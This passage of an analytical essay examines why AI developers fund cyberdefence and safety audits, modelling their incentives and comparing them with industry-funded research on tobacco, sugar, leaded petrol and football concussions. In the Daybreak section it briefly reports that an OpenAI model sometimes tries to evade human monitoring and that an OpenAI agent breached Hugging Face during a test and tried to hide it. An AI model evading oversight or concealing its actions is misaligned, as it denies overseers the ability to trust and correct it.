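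Pooled money is therefore easier to defend for checking a developer's claims than for choosing the whole field's research questions. An auditor paid from a levy can establish that a company broke its own rules, but researchers with no industry money are better placed to argue that the rules, or the models, should not exist.

The opposite objection is that outsiders lack the skill and access to be useful. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates for the Illinois audits at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Freedman and Hadfield think that assessors such as METR and Apollo Research, along with cybersecurity and accounting firms, already have much of the expertise, and that what is missing is a system that requires its use. Both views can be right, depending on how deep the audits need to be.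 Brundage and colleagues think assessors could probably cover the industry at the lower assurance levels, but could not immediately meet demand for the highest.

Outsiders may even have some advantages. Apollo Research, which hopes to inspect training runs itself, argues that one outside team can build expertise across several companies, while developers' own alignment staff are rushed during model development. Giving outsiders access is partly a technical problem, and engineers have made some progress on it. MINT Lab describes a test in August 2026 in which AVERI put questions to a small Google model without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing the model's internal workings. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, so the method still required some trust in the company.

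An equivalent of Gujarat's re-checks is harder to find for AI. Two people with the right equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria, and two competent teams may draw different behaviour out of the same model. A second auditor could repeat a sample of the first's tests and catch invented or selectively reported results, but would find it much harder to prove that the first had deliberately chosen easy tests.

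## What a developer gains by paying

From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to pay for audits, but no law requires OpenAI to subsidise water utilities or Anthropic to scan open-source code. How much a company spends voluntarily depends partly on what it expects in return. People who see this spending as a gift mostly want more of it, while those who see it as an investment expect the money to go where the returns are and to end when the returns end. The spending can easily be both, since a patch protects users just as well when the company that paid for it also gains a customer.

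### The private returns

A developer has a financial reason to prevent accidents with its own models. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says such a failure could hurt investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers.

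This return is larger for safety work than for defence projects. Safeguards on Claude make Anthropic less likely to be sued over it. Patching a web server mainly protects its owner, often from attackers using another company's model.

The incentive also weakens as the possible harm grows. The prospectus warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic could pay for some of the damage itself, since it had $131 billion on hand according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount, just as an insurer has none beyond its policy limit.

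The best-documented return is new customers, because developers sell the products they give away. About a week after announcing its $1 billion programme, OpenAI offered verified government bodies half-price access to Daybreak Blue, which uses its mainline models for common defensive work. They can also apply to use Daybreak Red, which provides specialised cyber models at the standard commercial price. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the subsidy also puts OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. Once staff have learned a tool and built procedures around it, their employer has a reason to keep paying for it.

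Anthropic would not need many new customers to recover the value of Glasswing's credits. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they brought in $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each, so extra business equal to 46 such customers would bring in $100 million a year. Glasswing had about 200 members by June. This comparison is only a rough guide, because revenue is not profit and some members, such as Amazon, were already close partners of Anthropic.

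The evidence on recruitment is weaker. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, argues that Anthropic can offer researchers both a chance to build extremely powerful AI and a reputation for taking its dangers seriously. It adds that OpenAI has lost a great deal of talent to Anthropic. This is a commentator's judgement without hiring data, and it concerns Anthropic's overall reputation rather than particular projects. In-house safety research probably attracts far more researchers than a subsidy for water utilities does.

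Early spending may also give a company influence over standards. OpenAI has published the design of its flaw-fixing system for others to adapt, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a scheme for deciding who counts as a legitimate defender. If governments later require this kind of vetting, the companies' schemes would be natural starting points. This gain is plausible but not yet well documented.

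Funding defence may also help a developer resist regulation, because it can argue that it is already dealing with the risk. Anthropic's experience suggests that this can backfire. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its position on safety may bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. In June 2026 it released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards for general use. Soon afterwards the US government, apparently worried that someone had bypassed those safeguards, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer until the government relented. Anthropic had spent months warning about its models' hacking abilities, which may well have made officials quicker to act.

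Finally, a good reputation might raise the price of a company's shares. Anthropic and OpenAI filed for stock-market listings a week apart in June, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). The Next Web thinks this gives both companies an interest in showing that their models have guardrails. The cover page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety.

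Yet Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks it plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic's safety spending were mainly meant to attract investors, the prospectus would probably emphasize it more. Security chiefs and potential recruits are probably more receptive to it than investors are.

### A small model of the incentive

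A simple model with invented numbers shows how private returns change what a company spends. Suppose that spending x million dollars on defence averts 20√x million dollars of harm. The square root gives diminishing returns, so averting twice as much harm costs four times as much.

Society gains the harm averted minus the cost, or 20√x − x. This gain is largest when the last dollar spent averts one dollar of harm. When spending is x, one more dollar averts 10/√x dollars of harm, which equals one dollar when x is 100. Society's best spending is therefore $100 million.

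Suppose the company bears only 20% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost sales. Its gain is 4√x − x, which is largest when 2/√x equals 1, so it spends $4 million. If defence spending also brings the company customers, recruits and a better reputation, together worth 8√x, its gain becomes 12√x − x. This is largest when 6/√x equals 1, so the company spends $36 million.

| Who decides | What they maximise | Spending ($ millions) | Harm averted ($ millions) | Harm averted minus spending ($ millions) |
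|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company bearing 20% of the harm | 4√x − x | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| The same company with private gains | 12√x − x | 36 | 120 | 84 |
| Society | 20√x − x | 100 | 200 | 100 |

(The last column leaves out the private gains, on the assumption that the company mostly takes them from rivals.)

A company that cares only about profit therefore spends nine times as much on defence, $36 million, when defence also helps its business. The public is much better off, but the company still spends too little. A law that made the company pay for 60% of the harm would raise its spending to the same $36 million with no private gains, and a law that made it pay for all of the harm would raise it to $100 million.

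Concern for others could have the same effect. Suppose the company gets no private gains but cares about other people's losses half as much as its own. Other people bear 80% of the harm, so spending x saves them 16√x. The company values that at half, or 8√x, which equals the private gains it replaces, so it would also spend $36 million. An outsider who saw only the total spending could not tell whether the company was motivated by concern for others or by private gain.

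The model assumes that defence spending doesn't change anything else the company does, which may be false. If a defence programme makes it easier for the company to justify releasing a riskier AI system, that release could cause more harm than the programme prevents.

### Which projects get the money

The motives differ more in which projects they lead a company to fund. Suppose a company can fund two projects that each avert harm worth 20√x. One uses the company's AI model to scan software for flaws, which also brings in customers. The other installs air cleaning in public buildings to slow outbreaks and brings in none.

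A company that wants customers spends $36 million on scanning and $4 million on air cleaning, so 90% of the money goes to the project that sells its product. A company that cares about other people's losses spends $36 million on each.

Splitting the first company's $40 million equally would avert about $179 million of harm, compared with $160 million under its own split. The loss is fairly small only because the two projects are equally valuable. If air cleaning averted twice as much harm for the same money, the company would still spend only $16 million on it and $36 million on scanning. The best amount for society to spend on air cleaning would then be $400 million.

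The actual programmes fit this pattern. Glasswing, Daybreak and Rosalind Biodefense all provide the funder's own models, while the plans for air cleaning and protective equipment come from the OpenAI Foundation, which has no product to sell. But the same pattern would appear if companies gave what they were best at providing, since OpenAI knows much more about AI models than about ventilation.

### What usage credits are worth

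Credits let a company announce a large sum that may cost it much less. Scanning software involves reading a lot of code, so Glasswing's members might use nine input tokens for every output token. At the input and output prices in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, a million tokens would then cost 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $125 = $35, and $100 million in credits would buy about 2.9 trillion tokens. If members used equal numbers of each, the average price would be $75 and the credits would buy only 1.3 trillion.

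What those 2.9 trillion tokens cost Anthropic is not public, but several figures help to bound it:

- PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026, so supplying its services cost about 56% of revenue.
- Sacra reports that revenue in the third quarter was 1.72 times Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which puts that spending at 58% of revenue. It includes more than serving customers, so running costs alone were lower.
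- mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* lists later models of the same class at $10 and $50 per million tokens. At those prices, 2.9 trillion tokens would sell for about $40 million.

The true cost could also be higher than these figures suggest. In a draft post published by accident and quoted by The Information, Anthropic described Mythos as "very expensive" to serve. Anthropic was also short of computing power at the time, and its service had become less reliable as demand outgrew its servers. When a company has no spare computing power, each free token costs it the revenue from one it could have sold.

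| Assumed cost as a share of list price | When this would be about right | Cost to Anthropic of $100 million in credits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Running costs are far below the list price | $20 million |
| 40% | Mythos Preview costs as much to run as later models sell for | $40 million |
| 56% | PitchBook's estimate for all of Anthropic's sales also holds for Mythos Preview at list price | $56 million |
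| 100% | Every free token displaces a full-price sale | $100 million |

These figures are all assumptions. Anthropic promised "up to" $100 million in credits, so any credits members leave unused cost it nothing. The programme's $4 million in cash could be from 4% to 17% of what Anthropic actually spends on it.

Some customers also pay far less than list price. Stratechery cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 subscription provides Claude tokens worth $8,000 at list price. Recipients might therefore otherwise have paid much less than $100 million for the same tokens. Anthropic subsidises these subscriptions heavily, so their price doesn't show what the tokens cost to supply.

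Even at list price, Glasswing was a small expense for Anthropic. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) puts the company's April revenue at an annual rate of $30 billion, or about $82 million a day. At that rate, the credits were worth a little over a day's revenue and the cash about an hour's.

OpenAI's $1 billion is harder to value because the company has given neither a list price nor a rate of subsidy. Suppose running the models costs half the list price. If OpenAI gives away access listed at $1 billion, it spends $500 million. If recipients instead get the half-price offer OpenAI made to governments, and the $1 billion is the total discount, OpenAI would supply access listed at $2 billion, collect $1 billion and spend $1 billion on running the models, so it would break even on the access. OpenAI has not said that it counts the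 money this way. In either case, it would also have to pay for the training and technical support.

The value to a recipient can differ from both the list price and the cost. A utility that avoids a serious attack gains far more than the price of the tokens. But as The Next Web notes, a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers", and may gain little from findings nobody has time to read.

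### What the timing of Daybreak can prove

OpenAI announced its $1 billion commitment to cyberdefence on 3 September 2026, the same day it launched GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had classified Astra as reaching the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model sometimes tries to evade human monitoring. It also reports that an OpenAI agent breached the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July and tried to hide what it had done, and that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares.

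The shared date was almost certainly deliberate. If a company has twelve notable launches, incidents or filings a year, scattered at random, an unrelated announcement would have only about a 3% chance of falling on the same day as one of them. But a company would announce a defence programme on launch day whether it wanted better headlines for a dangerous model or was worried about what the model made possible.

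The link to Hugging Face is weaker. OpenAI was already running Daybreak in June, so the July breach can't have prompted the programme as a whole, though it may have affected the size or date of the $1 billion. OpenAI also had other reasons to act in September. Attackers had recently hit American water systems, and more than 100 companies had called for urgent action a week earlier. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced the money while hosting 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, an event that presumably took time to arrange.

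Near-coincidences are also common. With the same twelve events a year, any given date has about a 40% chance of falling within a week of at least one. By PitchBook's dates, Anthropic expanded Glasswing the day after it filed for its listing. The programme was about two months old by then and Anthropic had always meant to extend it, so the timing is weak evidence that the listing prompted the expansion.

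Timing can rule out some causes, because a programme can't be a response to a later event. It can also show that a company coordinated two announcements, but not what the company would have spent without the launch, the breach or the listing. Internal records of when OpenAI approved the money, and whether it moved the date, would be much better evidence. If OpenAI hoped to draw attention away from the breach, it had limited success, since the Reuters report in The Straits Times mentions the breach in its second paragraph.

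### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview looks like a sacrifice, since a company normally wants to sell its best model to everyone. Anthropic gave safety as its reason. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards to control the most dangerous capabilities. In June Anthropic repeated that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built strong enough safeguards.

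Some outsiders found this convincing. Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, called the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off, although it meant he could not use the model himself. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* also describes concern among security specialists, but notes that critics have often accused AI companies of making ominous claims about their own work.

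There were also commercial reasons to restrict the release. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but told Nolan that the company probably lacked the computing power to offer Mythos widely. Anthropic's accidentally published draft supports this, since it said the model had to become "much more efficient" before any general release. Paulo Shakarian, who studies AI at Syracuse University, thought that working closely with a few selected companies would appeal to chief security officers. A restricted release also makes it harder for rivals to train cheaper models on Mythos's answers, a practice known as distillation.

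In June, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The release fits the safety explanation, because Anthropic had by then built safeguards. It also fits the commercial explanation if Anthropic had found more computing power or made the model cheaper to run.

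The continued restriction on Mythos 5 is more informative. Anthropic kept this version, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted partners. A shortage of computing power can't explain that, because Anthropic could evidently serve the underlying model to the public. Concern about misuse explains it well. Exclusive access may also have helped Anthropic's standing with large customers, but that seems a weaker reason to turn away everyone else who would have paid.

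Another of Fable's safeguards is harder to defend on safety grounds alone. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less useful to anyone building a competing frontier model, without telling them. It argued that speeding up developers with weaker safeguards would be dangerous, and expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It then backed down and said it would openly pass such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Stratechery took the original plan as evidence that Anthropic doesn't think anyone else should be building frontier models. It accepts that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, but considers this more worrying than cynicism, because sincere belief can excuse almost any decision that also helps the business.

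The safety concern was probably real, and probably enough by itself to justify restricting Mythos Preview. But if Anthropic couldn't have served the model widely in April anyway, holding it back cost the company less than it seemed to. The decision is therefore only weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a restriction were expensive.

### A foundation that owns shares in the developer

The OpenAI Foundation sells no models, so it has no direct incentive to win customers. But almost all its wealth is tied to OpenAI, in which it held shares worth about $140 billion at the end of 2025.

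A fall of 0.1% in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $140 million, more than its first resilience grants combined. A rise of 1% would add $1.4 billion, more than the minimum it promised to give across all its programmes over the following year. If a grantee discovered something that damaged confidence in OpenAI's models, the Foundation could easily lose more than it had spent on the grant.

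This conflict of interest could influence the people who run the Foundation even if they aren't greedy. They could sincerely reason that a higher OpenAI share price will pay for more medical research, and that a damaging finding about the company will leave less money for it. The conflict is harder to notice than an ordinary profit motive because protecting the company also looks like protecting the charity's work.

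The incentive is weaker for projects that have little to do with OpenAI's reputation. The Foundation's resilience programme covers research on whether ChatGPT harms young people, which could affect the share price, and on air cleaning, which is unlikely to.

Because the Foundation controls OpenAI, it could also order the company to act on a damaging finding even if the share price fell. In *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026), the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf argues that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is as important as whether the Foundation spends its wealth on charity. By that standard, delaying a dangerous model could do more for the Foundation's mission than any grant, though it might reduce the money available for grants.

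The Foundation could reduce its conflict of interest by selling shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere. It will probably have to sell some of its stake to meet its $25 billion commitment, and until it does, it has a reason to want a high OpenAI share price. It could also let a separate body with a fixed budget choose the grants for research on OpenAI's own models, so that a fall in the share price would not affect the people choosing them.

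### Signs that would tell the motives apart

Cash is better evidence of public purpose than credits, because a recipient can spend it on whatever it needs most. A developer that wanted only to reduce harm would still offer its model where it was the best tool, so credits don't prove a sales motive. But software security is now short of people to fix flaws, so a developer that mainly wanted flaws fixed would shift its spending towards engineers as the backlog grew. OpenAI has done some of this through its work with Trail of Bits. Anthropic's largest addition in August, the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, is meant for patching but consists of credits.

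A sharper test is whether recipients can use rivals' models. If a developer let a water utility spend its subsidy on any company's security model, the utility could still find and fix its flaws, but the developer might not gain a customer. A funder interested only in the repairs would have little reason to object, even on security grounds, since the rival could vet the utility itself. Daybreak's subsidy pays for OpenAI's products and Glasswing's credits pay for Claude, while the OpenAI Foundation's community grants can pay for any company's tools.

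It will take longer to see whether the spending continues when attention fades. OpenAI wants recipients to use up its $1 billion by early March 2027 and has not said what happens afterwards. On 23 September it offered the Ukrainian government access to Daybreak to help protect civilian infrastructure. The offer is mildly encouraging, but it came only three weeks after the $1 billion announcement and during the UN General Assembly, when attention was high.

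If OpenAI renews access for large banks and government agencies, that will be weak evidence of why it pays, because they may become profitable customers. Small water utilities and volunteer maintainers are less likely to. If OpenAI still pays for their access a year or two after its shares are listed, with no new model to launch and no recent breach to explain, sales and publicity will be much less convincing explanations.

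## Industries whose safety research protected their products

Internal records would be the best evidence of why OpenAI and Anthropic pay for defence, but outsiders can't see them. Lawsuits, leaks and university archives have opened the files of companies in several older industries that paid for research on their own products. Historians can compare what those companies told the public with what they told one another.

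### Tobacco

In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They agreed not to compete by suggesting that their own cigarettes were less risky. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached about 43 million people.

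In a statement preserved in the archive document *Jan. 4, 1954*, tobacco companies wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to jointly fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". They said a scientist of national repute would run the research and scientists with no interest in the industry would advise.

This arrangement was formally much like what people who hold the middle position now ask of AI developers. Rival companies pooled their money and outside scientists advised on how to spend it, but the companies kept control. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the new committee for the industry and housed it one floor below its own offices. The companies chose the advisory board and appointed nobody known to think that cigarettes caused disease.

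The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, paid for a lot of real science. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that by 1986 it had spent more than $130 million, which led to nearly 2,600 papers. But little of this work was about cigarettes. Clarence Cook Little, the committee's first scientific director, testified in 1960 that it had sponsored no studies of tobacco smoke or of disease rates among smokers. In a 1989 survey of scientists the council funded, only one in six said their research had anything to do with smoking and health.

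Most of those scientists believed that smoking caused serious disease, even though the industry funded them. It had paid them to study other subjects, and it could still cite their work. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received the council's grants.

Lawyers chose many of the projects that did bear on smoking. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), which draws on internal company documents, concludes that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects. Law firms paid for research on genes, stress and low-protein diets as possible alternative explanations for smokers' illnesses. According to Bero, lawyers at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson also screened scientific reports so that the company could use legal privilege to withhold them from people suing it.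 A chemist at R. J. Reynolds, another tobacco company, wrote in 1962 that much of his department's data remained unpublished because it concerned substances that cause or promote cancer, or material the company might patent.

Whistleblowers began circulating documents like these in the mid-1990s, and a 1998 settlement with 46 states released millions more. The federal government sued the companies in 1999. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had run a fraudulent scheme for more than 50 years. She found that by the time of the Frank Statement they had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. The Department of Justice quotes this finding in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, its brief defending the ruling. The brief presents only one side's case, but the companies told the appeals court that they were not challenging any of Kessler's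 findings of fact.

Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections and keep their documents open to the public. Kessler also barred them from re-creating the Council for Tobacco Research and two related bodies, which the 1998 settlement had dissolved (*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* covers this history). In 2009 an appeals court upheld liability for every defendant except two of the dissolved bodies, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009).

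The Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* reports that eleven senior people at Philip Morris violated a court order to preserve documents, for which the court fined the company $2.75 million.

### Sugar

Sugar producers set up a research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco committee. In 1954 the committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett (*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*).

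The best-known sugar case dates from 1965. Some researchers suspected that sugar contributed to heart disease, and the Sugar Research Foundation paid nutrition researchers at Harvard $6,500 (about $50,000 in 2016 money) to review the evidence. The foundation set the review's aim, suggested articles to include and saw drafts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967 with no mention of the foundation's money. The Harvard team criticized the studies that implicated sugar more harshly than those that implicated fat. It concluded that the only dietary changes needed to prevent heart disease were eating less cholesterol and replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat.

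The arrangement stayed hidden for almost 50 years. Cristin Kearns, a dentist turned researcher, found the letters in papers that scientists had left to university libraries, and published the story with Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz in 2016.

The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer objected in 2018 that this was hardly a conspiracy. Industry funding was normal at the time, the journal did not yet require authors to disclose it, and the Harvard researchers already thought that fat was the main problem. They had also taken money from the dairy industry, whose interests were opposed to the sugar industry's. This is good reason to doubt that $6,500 changed anyone's mind. But the foundation could choose people who already held a convenient view, and readers of the review could not know that it had. The advice about saturated fat also had some basis, and official American guidelines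 still recommend limiting it. The review misled readers mainly about the strength of the case against sugar.

In 2017, Kearns and colleagues described a clearer case of withholding. From 1968 the foundation paid for a rat study at the University of Birmingham. Early results suggested that sugar might raise blood fats through its effect on gut bacteria, and linked sugar to an enzyme associated with bladder cancer. When the researcher asked for about twelve more weeks to finish, the foundation ended the funding, and the results were never published. The unfinished study would have proved little about people, but it alerted the foundation to a possible danger that other scientists could have investigated.

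### Leaded petrol

In the 1920s General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and DuPont began selling tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops engines from knocking. In October 1924 the chemical killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and poisoned dozens more. Sales stopped the following spring. A committee of experts appointed by the US Surgeon General carried out a short study, found no good grounds for a ban and called for further research at public expense. The government did not provide the money, so the industry paid for the research.

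Most of the research went to Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe was also medical director of Ethyl, which sold the additive, and ran a laboratory founded in 1930 with money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. The sponsors could comment on manuscripts before publication. Kehoe was the leading American authority on lead and health for about four decades.

Kehoe argued that people naturally absorb and excrete small amounts of lead, and that it does no damage until blood contains about 80 micrograms per decilitre. US health authorities now follow up on a child with 3.5. Some of his evidence came from a remote area of Mexico with very few cars, where people also had lead in their bodies, but their glazed pottery contained lead. Kehoe also held that leaded petrol should stay on sale until someone demonstrated actual harm, and few people outside his laboratory had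 the means to do that.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had used lead isotopes to calculate the age of the Earth. Lead contamination kept spoiling his measurements, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory, and he went on to estimate how much lead the environment had contained before industry. In 1965 he argued that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount. If Patterson was right, Kehoe had compared contaminated people with other contaminated people, and the lead levels Kehoe considered normal were far above natural levels.

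Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and thought it naive but recommended publication, apparently expecting other experts to refute it. Patterson later said that oil-industry representatives had offered him money for research more helpful to them. He lost contracts with the American Petroleum Institute and the US Public Health Service, and in 1971 he was left out of an official panel on airborne lead. He could continue his work because he had other grants, as well as equipment that few others could match.

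American regulators began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined catalytic converters. Between 1976 and 1980, as the lead in petrol fell, the average lead level in Americans' blood dropped by 37%. The question was settled without leaked documents. Kehoe had published his main results and defended them openly, and they went largely unchallenged because few other people were doing the research.

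### American football

The National Football League set up a committee on mild brain injuries in 1994. Its chairman was Elliot Pellman, a team doctor who specialised in joint disease, and most of the members had ties to the league or its clubs. From 2003 the committee published a series of papers in the journal *Neurosurgery*, whose editor consulted for one of the league's teams. The committee reported that many players could safely return to the same game after a concussion, and that it had found no sign of lasting damage from repeated concussions.

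According to the papers, their data covered every concussion that team doctors had diagnosed between 1996 and 2001. In 2016 the *New York Times* found that more than 100 were missing, at least a tenth of the total. The league replied that it had never required clubs to report concussions and had not meant to mislead anyone. Even if that is true, the committee had described incomplete data as complete.

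As with lead, the challenge came from someone who didn't need the industry's data. Bennet Omalu, a pathologist in the Pittsburgh coroner's office, examined the brain of Mike Webster, a retired player. In 2005 he and his colleagues reported that Webster had a degenerative disease associated with repeated blows to the head. Members of the league's committee asked the journal to retract the paper, but it refused. In late 2009, after a congressional hearing, the committee's leaders resigned and a league spokesman acknowledged that concussions can cause long-term problems.

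The league's next attempt followed the middle position more closely. In 2012 it pledged $30 million for brain research to the foundation that raises money for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. The NIH was to choose the projects. In 2015 it chose a $16 million study led by Robert Stern of Boston University, who had criticised the league. League officials and advisers questioned Stern's objectivity, and the NIH ended up paying for the study from its own budget.

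Democratic staff of a House of Representatives committee concluded in 2016 that the league had improperly tried to influence the choice. One of the league's advisers who objected had been on a team competing for the same grant. The league denied doing anything improper and said it had raised its concerns through the proper channels. The partnership ended in 2017 with about $16 million unspent.

The separation between funder and research worked in one sense, because the NIH could fund Stern's team with $16 million of its own. A body funded entirely by the league would have had to drop the study or risk losing its donor. The AI Safety Fund would be in a similar position if its company donors objected to a grant.

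### Paying to clean up

An industry can also pay to reduce a product's harm without changing the product. In 1953, the year Vermont banned the sale of beer in throwaway bottles, American packaging and drinks companies founded Keep America Beautiful, a nonprofit that campaigns against litter. Its most famous advertisement, from 1971, used the slogan "People start pollution. People can stop it."

The slogan put the blame on people who littered rather than on the companies that had stopped taking bottles back for refilling. In the 1970s several states adopted deposit laws, which give buyers a small refund for each container they return. Packaging companies fought these laws, and in 1976 environmental groups left Keep America Beautiful's advisory council because the organization's leaders opposed the laws too. Plastics companies later promoted recycling, though an industry speaker had expressed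 "serious doubt" in 1974 that recycling plastic would ever pay. By 2018 the United States was recycling only about 9% of its plastic waste.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues class plastic recycling with cigarette filters as partial remedies whose benefits industry has exaggerated. They also describe carmakers blaming drivers and pedestrians for accidents, and fossil fuel companies sponsoring work on people's carbon footprints. Tobacco companies ran programmes to discourage young people from smoking. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that these programmes were really meant to fight regulation, and that they either had no effect or increased smoking among the young.

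Critics could make the same charge against "resilience" in AI. Alex Heath observed that the word presents the technology as something for society to withstand. Much of the resilience work falls to utility engineers and volunteer maintainers, who must deal with flaws that became urgent because companies built models able to exploit them.

The natural reply is that society needs both kinds of work. Somebody has to pick up the bottles already lying by the road, whatever the law on deposits. Likewise, software already contains flaws, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Clean-up can also achieve a lot. Keep America Beautiful's own survey found 61% less visible litter in 2009 than in 1969, although deposit laws and better waste collection presumably account for some of the drop.

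This reply is right about the work but doesn't fully answer the charge. The harm came from using the litter campaign as a reason not to regulate bottles, not from picking up litter. A better test of a developer is therefore what it does about its own models while it funds everyone else's defences.

By that test, AI developers' record so far is mixed, but somewhat better than the packaging companies'. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview while funding Glasswing, which is roughly like a bottler changing its bottles while paying for litter collection. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois audit law. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has personally helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against many state AI laws.

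### Who controlled what

The table applies the five controls to each case. The league's grant to the NIH has its own row because it was set up so differently from the league's committee.

| Case | Who paid | Who chose the questions and people | Who granted access | Who could publish | Who had to act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco research committee | Cigarette companies, jointly | The companies, their lawyers and a board they appointed | The companies, for their internal research | Grantees; the companies held back internal work | Nobody, until the courts intervened |
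| Sugar review | Sugar producers | The foundation | None needed, since the studies were public | The Harvard team, after the foundation saw drafts | Nobody |
| Lead laboratory | Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont | Kehoe and his sponsors | The companies, for their workers and plants | Kehoe, after sponsors' comments | Nobody, until regulators acted in the 1970s |
| Football committee | The league | The league | The league and its clubs | The committee | Nobody; the league decided |
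| Football grant to the NIH | The league pledged; the NIH paid for the disputed study | The NIH, despite the league's objections | Former players who volunteered | The researchers | Nobody |
| Anti-litter campaigns | Packaging and drinks companies | The companies and the nonprofit they founded | None needed | The nonprofit | Nobody; the campaigns appealed to individuals |

Two weaknesses recur in these cases. The funder chose the questions or the people in every case except the NIH grant, where it tried to influence the choice. No funder had to change its product because of the findings unless a court or regulator eventually forced it to.

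Secrecy about who paid was less common. The cigarette companies announced their committee in hundreds of newspapers, and the football committee was openly part of the league. Disclosure would have helped readers of the sugar review but would have made little difference to the tobacco committee. Pooling the cigarette companies' money did not help either, because they all wanted the same answer.

Independent researchers have less access to the evidence they need in AI than they did in lead and football. Patterson could measure lead in seawater without asking Ethyl, and Omalu could examine Webster's brain. Outsiders can likewise test public AI models, but they can't test unreleased ones or see internal records without the developer's consent.

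Most of the AI programmes described earlier share both recurring weaknesses, so they could fail in a similar way. How likely this is depends on how similar the industries are.

### How far the comparison holds

Unlike cigarette companies, which denied the danger of their products, AI developers announce it. Anthropic's admission that nobody yet had adequate safeguards for models like Mythos Preview is close to the opposite of the Frank Statement. Cigarette makers also agreed not to compete on safety, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI do. These differences greatly weaken the comparison with tobacco, at least for the general question of whether AI is dangerous. No evidence like the tobacco archive shows that AI companies' private beliefs on that question differ from their public statements. But the tobacco archive became public only through leaks and lawsuits, so the lack of similar evidence about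 AI companies proves little.

The difference weakens the comparisons with lead and football much less. Kehoe accepted that lead was poisonous but argued that people could use it safely below a certain level. The football league accepted that players got concussions, but told them in 2007 that research had not shown permanent problems from having more than one or two, if each injury was managed properly. In both cases the industry admitted the hazard and gave false reassurance about how well it was under control. An AI developer makes the same kind of claim when it announces that a model is dangerous but that its safeguards are good enough for release. The claim may be true, but sales depend on it, so lead and football are better guides than tobacco to what might go wrong.

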